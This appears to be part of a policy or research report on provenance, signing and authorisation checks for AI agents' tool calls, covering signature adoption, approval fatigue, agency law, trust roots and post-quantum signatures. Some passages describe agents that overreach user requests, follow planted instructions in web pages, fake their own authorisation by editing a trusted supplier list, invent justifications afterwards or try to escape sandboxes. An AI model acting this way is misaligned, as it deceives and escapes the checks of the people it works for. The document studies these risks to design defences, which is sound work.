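Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, without any signatures. Half of them were online for about three hours or less. Waiting relies on somebody else finding the malware first, and it delays urgent fixes. Still, it combines well with pnpm's rule, which flags all five releases that a one-day delay would have missed.

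Pinning a signer can also cause false alarms if the pin is too exact. Santos-Grueiro looked at packages with at least two releases signed through short-lived certificates, as in Sigstore. Pinning the full certificate identity raised an alarm for 75.8% of them, largely because that identity includes the branch or version tag, which often changes. Ignoring the branch or tag lowered the figure to 13.9%.

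### Tools that have no record

A rule requiring provenance for every tool would block far more than pnpm's rule does, because many packages have never had provenance. The table gives the shares Santos-Grueiro found in five registries.

| Registry | Language | Sampled packages with build provenance |
|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 43% |
| PyPI | Python | 40% |
| crates.io | Rust | None, though 13% have an unsigned record of the workflow that published them |
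| RubyGems | Ruby | None in the main records, though 5.9% of releases have a Sigstore-style signature |
| Maven Central | Java | None in the main records, though 0.1% of releases have a Sigstore-style signature |

These figures probably overstate adoption, because a package counts if any of its releases has a record, and the samples include only packages that release regularly. Popular packages are also more likely to have provenance. On npm, 51.4% of them did, compared with 25.9% of randomly chosen packages.

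A company that required build provenance today would therefore have to reject more than half of the sampled npm packages, nearly all of them presumably harmless. It also couldn't assume that a package with provenance will keep it, since 19 of the 188 packages that had published a stable release with provenance later published one without it.

### The work of signing and writing rules

With Sigstore's short-lived keys, publishers don't have to store or distribute long-lived ones. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 security practitioners, 13 of whom worked at organisations that used Sigstore. Eight praised how easy it was to use, and one said that signing took one command and verifying took another.

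The practitioners had more trouble with the systems around the signature. Four mentioned limits on how many signatures the public service would handle, and six complained about the documentation. Companies that want to keep their records private can run their own copy of Sigstore, but only two of the interviewees had managed to set one up. One also mentioned the effort of monitoring the log, which is how publishers discover signatures forged in their name.

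Kalu and colleagues found many of their interviewees through people who help run in-toto, the framework behind SLSA's attestations. A small firm with no security specialist would probably find the work harder than these interviewees did. Kalu and colleagues also ran a survey to measure how common the problems were, but got only seven usable responses in five months.

The company that uses the tools must write rules for its agents, and people seem reluctant to commit to firm ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another let a language model decide, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"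 for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. They answered fewer prompts than those who approved every action (10.9 on average instead of 18), but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent on the rules. They also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. The study compared the three designs as a whole, so it can't show which feature caused the difference.

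If the finance manager likewise marked every payment as "ask", a standing grant to the accounts agent would save no work.

### Approving without reading

Asking a person about every call takes a lot of time. If the manager spends 15 seconds on each of the accounts agent's 200 daily calls, checking them takes 50 minutes a day, and in practice people soon stop reading the requests.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone proves little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check by a language model blocked 89% of the same commands.

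Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so real users may be more careful. Even so, the drop over a session fits other evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that participants' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

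Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In another 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

People who switch off approval prompts may still be paying attention to the work as a whole. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

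For provenance, this evidence favours letting the enforcement point decide whenever it can. If each prompt named the tool's verified publisher, the manager would probably have stopped reading that line by the fiftieth prompt. If software settled 99% of the accounts agent's calls, the manager would have only two questions a day and might give each some thought.

### Small publishers and powerful gatekeepers

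Under a provenance requirement, a student who publishes a free currency conversion tool might only have to sign it with a consistent key, or might also have to prove their legal identity. Android, Google's mobile operating system, shows what proving identity can involve.

*Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to come from verified developers since 30 September 2026. Google plans to extend the rule worldwide in 2027. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a full account costs $25 and requires identity verification. Organisations also need a business number, which can take up to 28 days to obtain. Developers who don't want to show a government ID can get a free account, but can share their apps with only 20 devices. Developers in countries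 under US sanctions can't complete verification, and a developer who has lost an app's signing key can't register that app.

Google argues that a verified identity makes it harder for criminals to return with a new app after Google removes the old one. This is a real benefit that an anonymous key can't provide, because a criminal can make another key in a second. But identity checks aren't foolproof. Fox Tempest, which sold code signing to other criminals, very likely used stolen identities to get its credentials.

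The campaign group Keep Android Open objects that developers will need Google's approval even to share an app with friends and family. Users can still install unverified apps, but only after changing a setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. Google designed the delay to interrupt scammers who pressure their victims. Apps that a company distributes to its own managed devices are exempt, because the company has already vetted them. A company could likewise endorse the student's currency tool after testing it, without the student having to prove anything to a central authority.

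Gatekeepers can also shut out established publishers by mistake. In 2026, Microsoft suspended accounts that the developers of VeraCrypt (disk encryption) and WireGuard (network encryption) used to sign Windows software. Windows Central quotes WireGuard's creator, Jason Donenfeld: "I cannot sign drivers, which means I cannot ship updates for WireGuard for Windows." CPO Magazine quotes Microsoft as saying that the accounts had not passed identity verification. VeraCrypt's developer complained of getting no warning and only automated replies, according to heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard*, which also reported that a solution was in sight.

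Sigstore similarly depends on companies such as GitHub and Google to confirm who is signing. If GitHub suspended the payment firm's account, the firm's workflow could no longer get the identity token it needs to sign a new version of `send_payment`. Customers could keep using the old version, but a security fix would have to wait or reach them without the usual evidence. The firm could prepare by registering a second signing identity with another provider and telling its customers about it.

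### What the logs reveal

A public log helps outsiders detect forged signatures, but it also shows competitors what a company is building and how often it releases new versions. Several practitioners interviewed by Kalu and colleagues considered Sigstore's log unsuitable for private software, and one warned that a company must be careful about who can see it and when.

Zhou's log of agents' interactions stores hashes instead of the contents. This hides long, unpredictable texts well, but a short payment order is easy to guess. Suppose the log contains the plain hash of an order to pay one of 200 suppliers an amount up to 1,000 euros. With 100,000 possible amounts in cents, there are only 20 million possible orders. A laptop could hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to each order before hashing it, and disclose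 the number only to an auditor.

### The move to post-quantum signatures

Most signatures in use today, including those in AIP and in Zhou's basic design, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum signatures, that should resist such a computer.

The move to post-quantum cryptography has recently become more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so a company can't tell from the statement whether its own signatures are affected. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of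 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster move.

The new signatures are much larger. The table compares Ed25519, the scheme that AIP uses, with the smallest versions of two of NIST's standards.

| Scheme | Signature | Public key |
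|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes |

The extra size hardly matters for stored records. If each log entry grew from 250 bytes to 5,000, the accounts agent's 50,000 calls a year would take up 250 megabytes.

Tokens that travel with each call are a bigger problem. An AIP token with two handovers takes up about 1,200 bytes, and Prakash gives an 8-kilobyte limit for the part of a web request that carries it. Replacing the signature and public key in each of the token's three blocks with ML-DSA-44 versions adds about 3,600 bytes per block, which brings the token to about 12 kilobytes. For web requests in general, AIP lets a client send a short reference instead of a large token, but the server must then fetch the token, which takes longer than all the signature checks. Macaroons largely avoid the problem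 because they use HMAC, which has short codes and does not depend on the same mathematical problems as the signatures being replaced.

A broken signature scheme would also cast doubt on old records. If someone could work out the payment firm's private key from its public one, they could forge a release record and date it March 2026. A transparency log would help investigators, provided that its hash function was still secure and several parties had kept copies of its earlier roots. A forged record would be missing from the log as it stood in March.

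New signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but it suggests that companies should be able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. Zhou's design allows this by specifying what each check must establish and leaving the choice of algorithm open.

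### How often to check

A check can run once per session, once for each new version of a tool, or before every call. How often it should run depends on how quickly the facts being checked can change and whether the check needs a network request or a person.

| When the check runs | What it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a session | The agent's identity and its complete set of tools | A tool that changes during the session |
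| When a tool is new or has changed | The publisher's signature, build attestations and human approval | A revoked key, or new software behind the same definition |
| Before every call | The grant, payee, amount and expiry time | A bad decision within the limits |

Build attestations don't change after a release, so there is little reason to check them before every payment. Even if `send_payment` had 600 of them, verifying the signatures once at Zhou's speed would take about 20 ms, plus download time.

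Hashing the agent's tools takes so little time that it could be part of every call. Zhou's software hashes ten tools in about 5 microseconds, so doing this 200 times a day would take about a thousandth of a second. Obtaining the current definitions takes much longer because it requires a request to each server. A company might accept definitions that are a few minutes old when the agent reads an invoice, but request new ones before the agent moves money.

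### When a check gives no answer

When a revocation service is down, the enforcement point must either let calls through (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). The same choice arises whenever a record is missing, and refusing may keep out a security fix, as in the semver case.

Suppose a delayed payment costs the company 20 euros in late fees and a fraudulent one costs it 480. Refusing a doubtful payment is cheaper if the chance of fraud is more than 20 ÷ (20 + 480), or 4%. Now suppose the agent is only trying to read a public web page, and a harmful page would cost the company about 5 euros to fix. If refusing causes the same 20-euro delay, it is cheaper only if the chance of harm is more than 80%. These probabilities are hard to estimate, but the two thresholds are far enough apart that even rough guesses are useful.

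Some systems compromise between the two. Yan's software asks the user to decide when no rule applies or its classifier fails. Claude Code's automated check hands decisions back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Both depend on the user being available and paying attention. When the newest version of a package fails the check, recent versions of pnpm can instead install the newest version that passes. This keeps the work going, but the older version may have a known flaw.

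Failing closed is most dangerous when nobody can correct a mistake. Browsers once let websites pin their own keys, using a standard called HPKP. A site that lost or changed its keys could lock out its visitors, and Chrome dropped the feature. A company that has pinned the payment firm's key can recover more easily, because it can phone the firm, confirm the new key and approve it by hand. It should decide in advance who may approve a new key, since a criminal could also phone the company and claim to have one.

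## Whether every action should carry provenance

Under the strictest version of the proposal, the accounts agent would need a valid record to look up Harlan Paper's opening hours as well as to pay its invoice. The argument for such a rule has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers cannot assign responsibility for an action unless they know who offered it and who authorised it.
2. A model cannot reliably establish this from the text it reads.
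3. A check outside the model can.
4. If some actions are exempt, attackers and careless users will turn to the exempt route.
5. Therefore no action should be exempt.

Erik P, an individual practitioner, argues for this view in *Response to Consultation*, a 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The board's report had accepted that people cannot watch agents' decisions in real time at scale, and Erik P concludes that "governance must attach to the action". Erik P proposes that a machine should verify identity, provenance, consent, authorisation and liability at the moment of execution, and keep a tamper-evident receipt. Erik P compares this to using another bank's cash machine, which pays out only after several independent checks and leaves a record that the banks use to settle up later.

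### Responsibility without a record

Courts often assign responsibility without a provenance record. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, and it did not need a signature to establish whose chatbot it was. The airline had argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called a "remarkable" submission (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). Legislators could also make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault.

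But Air Canada was the only party that could plausibly be blamed. If a payment through `send_payment` goes wrong, the company using the agent may blame the payment firm, which may blame the hosting company or the agent's developer. Strict liability would settle who compensates the victim, but the company would still need evidence to recover its loss from whoever caused it.

Records supply facts but don't determine their legal consequences. In the filing for its share offering, quoted by Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic warns investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the user or the company that deployed it. Even a perfect set of signatures would not settle that question. The first premise is therefore too strong. Overseers can often assign responsibility without provenance, but it gets harder with every extra party.

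### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has long dealt with incomplete records of authority. Blycha and colleagues explain that an agent has actual authority if the principal grants it expressly, or if it follows from the circumstances, such as the agent's position or what is reasonably incidental to an express grant. An agent has apparent (or ostensible) authority if the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may act. The principal may then be bound even without having granted any authority.

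Suppose the finance manager tells a human clerk to pay Harlan Paper's invoice, and the clerk also pays a bank charge of two euros that the manager never mentioned. The clerk probably had implied authority to pay the charge. If the manager later dismisses the clerk without telling suppliers, and the clerk then orders more paper in the company's name, the company may have to pay because the clerk still appeared to act for it.

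These rules apply to software only by analogy. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents at common law. The analogy is still useful because it shows that a capability token leaves out implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science and points out that human agents rarely get a complete one. Implied authority fills the gaps, and according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), it depends on what the agent "reasonably understands" at the time.

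A token contains only express authority. If the manager forgot to allow for the bank charge, the enforcement point will refuse it. A looser limit would let the charge through, but it would also let some mistakes through. The company could have the model judge what is reasonably incidental, but that would return the decision to the model, which the check was supposed to constrain.

Signed grants could spare outsiders some guesswork about an agent's authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that a supplier who can automatically check that authority has less need to rely on appearances. However, Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential could create apparent authority even if it misstates what the principal granted. If the manager meant to allow 500 euros and the software signed a grant for 50,000, a supplier who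 relied on the signed figure might have a good claim to the larger amount, in which case the record would have increased the company's liability.

### Could a better model do the checking?

The second premise is the most secure, because a tool definition doesn't contain the evidence that a model would need.

A capable model with a shell could fetch the provider's public key and verify the signature itself. This is consistent with the premise about text, since the evidence would come from the cryptography. But the company would still need a separate check, because a deceived model could skip the verification, use the wrong key, or report a success that never happened. Outside software would have to confirm that the model had verified the signature properly, so that software might as well verify the signature directly.

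### What an outside check can establish

The third premise holds only in a narrower form. The enforcement point can verify that a particular key signed a particular record and that the record covers the call, but not that the provider means well. Publishers can sign tools that leak data. A defender can fairly reply that provenance was never meant to prove good intentions, and that it lets the company exclude unknown providers and know which firm to pursue if a tool causes harm.

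People may still infer more from a valid record than it shows. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies. TRUSTe claimed to verify the policies but often did no checks. Edelman (2009) found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. One likely reason is that a dubious website has more to gain from a certificate than a well-known website does.

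*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) describes a draft format for records of agents' actions and gives two warnings, headed "A Reference Is Not a Proof" and "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty". The record of a payment, for example, can contain a reference to the permission behind it, but a verifier must not trust the record more until it has fetched that permission and confirmed that it covers the same action. A hash can reveal later changes to the record, but not whether the record was false when the software wrote it.

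False assurance depends partly on presentation. A screen that shows "signed by the payment firm's key" is less likely to mislead the manager than one that shows a green tick. But the TRUSTe case suggests that a certifier can fail even if the wording is accurate, so somebody has to check the certifiers too.

### Where the chain of trust stops

Every chain of authority has to end at a trust root, because otherwise it would go on forever or loop back on itself.

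*Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) is a draft design for certifying the sources from which agents get data. An authority for a field such as medicine signs each source's certificate, and a root authority signs the medical authority's certificate and its own. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so verifiers trust the root's only because they have already decided to accept it. Bondar suggests that a consortium or standards body run the root, keep its key offline and publish every certificate it issues to the authorities below it. These precautions make abuse harder to commit and easier to notice, but they don't prove that whoever runs the root deserves trust.

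Provenance only moves trust from tool providers to a few authorities. This can still help, because a company that can't investigate thousands of providers can watch those authorities and replace one that fails.

How much provenance helps depends on how the verifier combines its trust roots. Suppose each root has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the verifier accepts a signature from any one of 100 roots, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If it requires signatures from two particular roots, the chance that both are compromised is one in a million.

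Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, take the second approach to guard against a compromised log. Their draft has companies register records with more than one transparency log and compare the results. They acknowledge that this fails if all the log operators collude.

Who runs the root is also a political question. Blycha and colleagues want an independent public registry of agents, because AI companies would have a conflict of interest if they ran the system governing their own products. A state that ran the registry could exclude people from it, which is a reason to have more than one registry.

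### Who uses an exempt route?

Some evidence supports the fourth premise. Developers who exempted every version of axios from pnpm's provenance rule would also have let in a malicious version. Erik P adds that security controls slow deployment, so people skip them if nothing enforces them.

But an exemption helps an attacker only if the exempt action is useful to them. A web search can be, even if Harlan Paper's opening hours seem worthless to an attacker, because a search also sends text out. An agent that has just read the payroll file could search for an employee's name and salary, which would reveal both to whoever runs the search service. The page that comes back could also contain planted instructions. Most actions that contact the outside world carry similar risks, but a function that rounds a number inside a sandbox does not.

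The premise also counts against a universal rule, because a rule strict enough to close every small gap could push people towards a much larger one. If it takes a week to get a simple tool approved, some employees will use their own agents on their own accounts, where the company checks nothing. Blycha and colleagues believe that unapproved agents are already in use inside most organisations, although they give no figures.

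### No exempt routes, or no exempt actions?

The premises support a rule that no action may bypass the enforcement point, but they don't show that every action needs a full record of who offered it, when, and under what authority. For example, the enforcement point could let the agent look up public pages under a standing rule, such as "short queries only, and none after reading a confidential file", without requiring a signature from each website.

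Requiring provenance for every action adds human work, even though computers can check signatures with very little computation. Suppose a company uses 50 tools, five of which can move money, delete data or send it outside. If keeping one tool's records in order takes half an hour a month, full provenance takes 25 hours a month for all 50 tools and 2.5 hours for the five. Most of the extra 22.5 hours is spent on harmless actions, in addition to the problems of blocked installs and approval fatigue.

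Some actions are too small to record sensibly. Chan and colleagues (2025) think linking mouse clicks to agents is probably infeasible, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. South and colleagues see no need for extra authorisation when an agent only searches the web or generates an image.

Recording provenance also puts privacy at risk. In the architecture that Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose, every record of a job shares an identifier, so that auditors can follow the job from one service to the next. The services could use the same identifier to track the user. Even if the public log contains only hashes, anyone reading it can see that something happened and when. These risks may be worth taking for a payment, but recording millions of trivial lookups would build up a detailed picture of people's lives with little benefit to oversight.

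### If the agent itself has bad aims

An agent might pursue aims that its principal does not share, because of a flaw in its training or because somebody has tampered with the model. South and colleagues point out that structured permissions constrain even a misaligned agent, because they don't depend on how the model interprets its instructions. The agent could still do harm within those permissions, for instance by paying a duplicate invoice.

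A badly motivated agent could also try to manufacture good records, and Bondar calls one way of doing this self-licensing. Suppose the company treats its supplier list as a trusted source, and the accounts agent can edit the list. The agent adds Marlow Trading, reads the list back, and requests a payment to Marlow Trading, whose name now comes from a trusted source. Bondar tested a formal model of this with software that explores the model's possible states. When agents could not write to trusted sources, the software explored 286 states and found no self-licensing. When they could, it found a case after three steps.

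The simplest defence is to give the agent read-only access to the list. The company could also treat anything the agent wrote as untrusted when the agent reads it again, or have a person review every change.

Provenance is more useful for explaining an action afterwards. Kuehlewind and Birkholz assume the agent is untrustworthy, so in their design the payment firm records each request as received, and the agent cannot alter the record. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) warns that a model that has to justify itself afterwards will probably make up its reasons. The reasoning it wrote at the time may not reflect what drove the decision either.

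A record of the agent's inputs could help investigators tell a deceived agent from a malicious one. Rampalli's format can link an action to the source of the information behind it. If Marlow Trading's account number came from an invoice, an outsider probably deceived the agent. If the number doesn't appear in anything the agent read, investigators have reason to suspect the model itself, although models also invent numbers by mistake.

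OpenAI expects attribution to discourage people from misusing agents, because investigators could trace the harm to the person responsible. Provenance records probably would not deter the agent itself. Blycha and colleagues note that punishment works on people through their bodies, assets and feelings, and has not been shown to change what an agent does next. People can still use the records to decide which permissions to withdraw and which model to stop using.

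### Four positions

Most published proposals fall near one of four positions. The table applies each to two actions by the accounts agent.

| Position | Looking up opening hours | Paying 480 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance for every action | Needs a valid record | Needs a valid record |
| Provenance scaled to the stakes | Needs a log entry at most | Needs a valid record |
| Containment or monitoring first | Allowed within the sandbox | Allowed within fixed limits, or unless a monitor objects |
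| Identifiers and activity logs | Appears in the log | Appears in the log, and the payment firm may require the agent's identifier |

Hardly anyone defends requiring provenance for every action. Erik P's more detailed proposal, which went to NIST in January 2026, has the rule "no credential, no action", but applies it only to high-impact external actions and excludes ordinary chatbots. At Bondar's strictest level, all outside data reaches the agent through a provenance layer, but Bondar thinks exploratory research can do without provenance.

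Blycha and colleagues come closer to requiring provenance for every action. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would link every registered agent to a legally responsible person and evaluate each governed act as it happens. They recommend that organisations admit only registered agents to activities that may have legal consequences, which is still not every activity. They are running simulations to test the design and have not yet reported results. A universal rule is attractive because nobody has to predict which actions will turn out to matter.

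If companies scale provenance to the stakes, someone has to predict the stakes of each action. Bondar suggests logging the source for general lookups, requiring signatures for business intelligence, and requiring full verification for medical decisions, legal research and financial trading. When the check is unavailable, Erik P would stop payments but let low-impact, reversible actions continue for a limited time on the last valid approval. OpenAI would leave identification optional in many circumstances but let a bank demand it before a transaction. Under all these schemes the prediction can be wrong, because a file that seems harmless to read may contain the payroll.

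Those who favor containment would first limit what the agent can reach. David C's advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre fits this position. In September 2026, NVIDIA launched a platform that runs each agent in an isolated sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine any that tries to escape. Such limits work no matter who offered an action, and they also cover actions nobody offered.

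Tools for intervening in an agent's actions or undoing them also have a practical advantage. Chan and colleagues observe that these tools help the first company to adopt them, whereas an agent's identifier is useless until other parties recognise it.

Monitoring is less dependable than a sandbox. OpenAI warns that using a second model to review everything the first one writes may at least double the computing required, and that text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor. Outsiders learn little from either method. Harlan Paper can't see the company's sandbox, and even if it could, it wouldn't learn whether the agent had permission to place an order.

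The fourth position deals with that problem by identifying the agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They called for more research before anyone adopts these measures, partly because they could put privacy at risk and concentrate power in a few companies. The 2025 paper on infrastructure adds ways to link agents to legal identities, certify their properties and reverse their actions. South and colleagues add a token that a user issues to delegate specific permissions to a specific agent. OpenAI's version includes a ledger of the agent's actions, which people can review without approving each one in advance.

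With an identifier and a log, the payment firm would know which agent had called it, and investigators could see what the agent did. Neither would show whether `send_payment` came from the genuine provider, so this approach addresses a different part of the problem from code signing.

Demand for provenance seems to be growing. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised, or deciding who is liable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes infrastructure for identifying agents as increasingly important, but tools for detecting and remedying harm as less mature.

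A company can combine all four approaches, so the disagreement is about which to adopt first. For an agent that works mainly inside one company, containment looks like the better start because it limits losses without anyone else's cooperation. Provenance and identifiers become more valuable when agents deal with strangers, who can't rely on controls they can't inspect.

### What law and standards require

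Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear directly on oversight, and both apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding its output or stopping it. Neither requires the log to be signed or to record who offered each action.

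Neither article applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered from the first date, while one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk.

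In the United States, NIST has asked for public comment on the security of AI agents that cause lasting changes outside their own systems. In January, Erik P submitted a comment urging NIST to define standards for agents' identity and provenance and to publish a short specification for checks made when an agent acts. NIST's request imposes no duties, and the submission is one person's proposal.

Bondar, Rampalli, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose more detailed designs in drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. These drafts have no official standing, and each lasts at most six months unless somebody renews or replaces it. Bondar's ran until 2 September 2026 and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's until 19 November, while Rampalli's runs until 6 January 2027.

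Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose the broadest set of records. For the payment to Harlan Paper, an interaction record would hold the manager's instruction, and an action record would show the request that reached the payment firm. If the accounts agent asked a helper to check the invoice, a delegation record would list the permissions the agent passed on. If the manager raised the agent's limit halfway through, an authorisation transition record would show the limit before and after.

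An auditor could put the records in order and work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. The draft leaves the exact formats to later specifications, so two companies that adopted it today might not be able to read each other's records.
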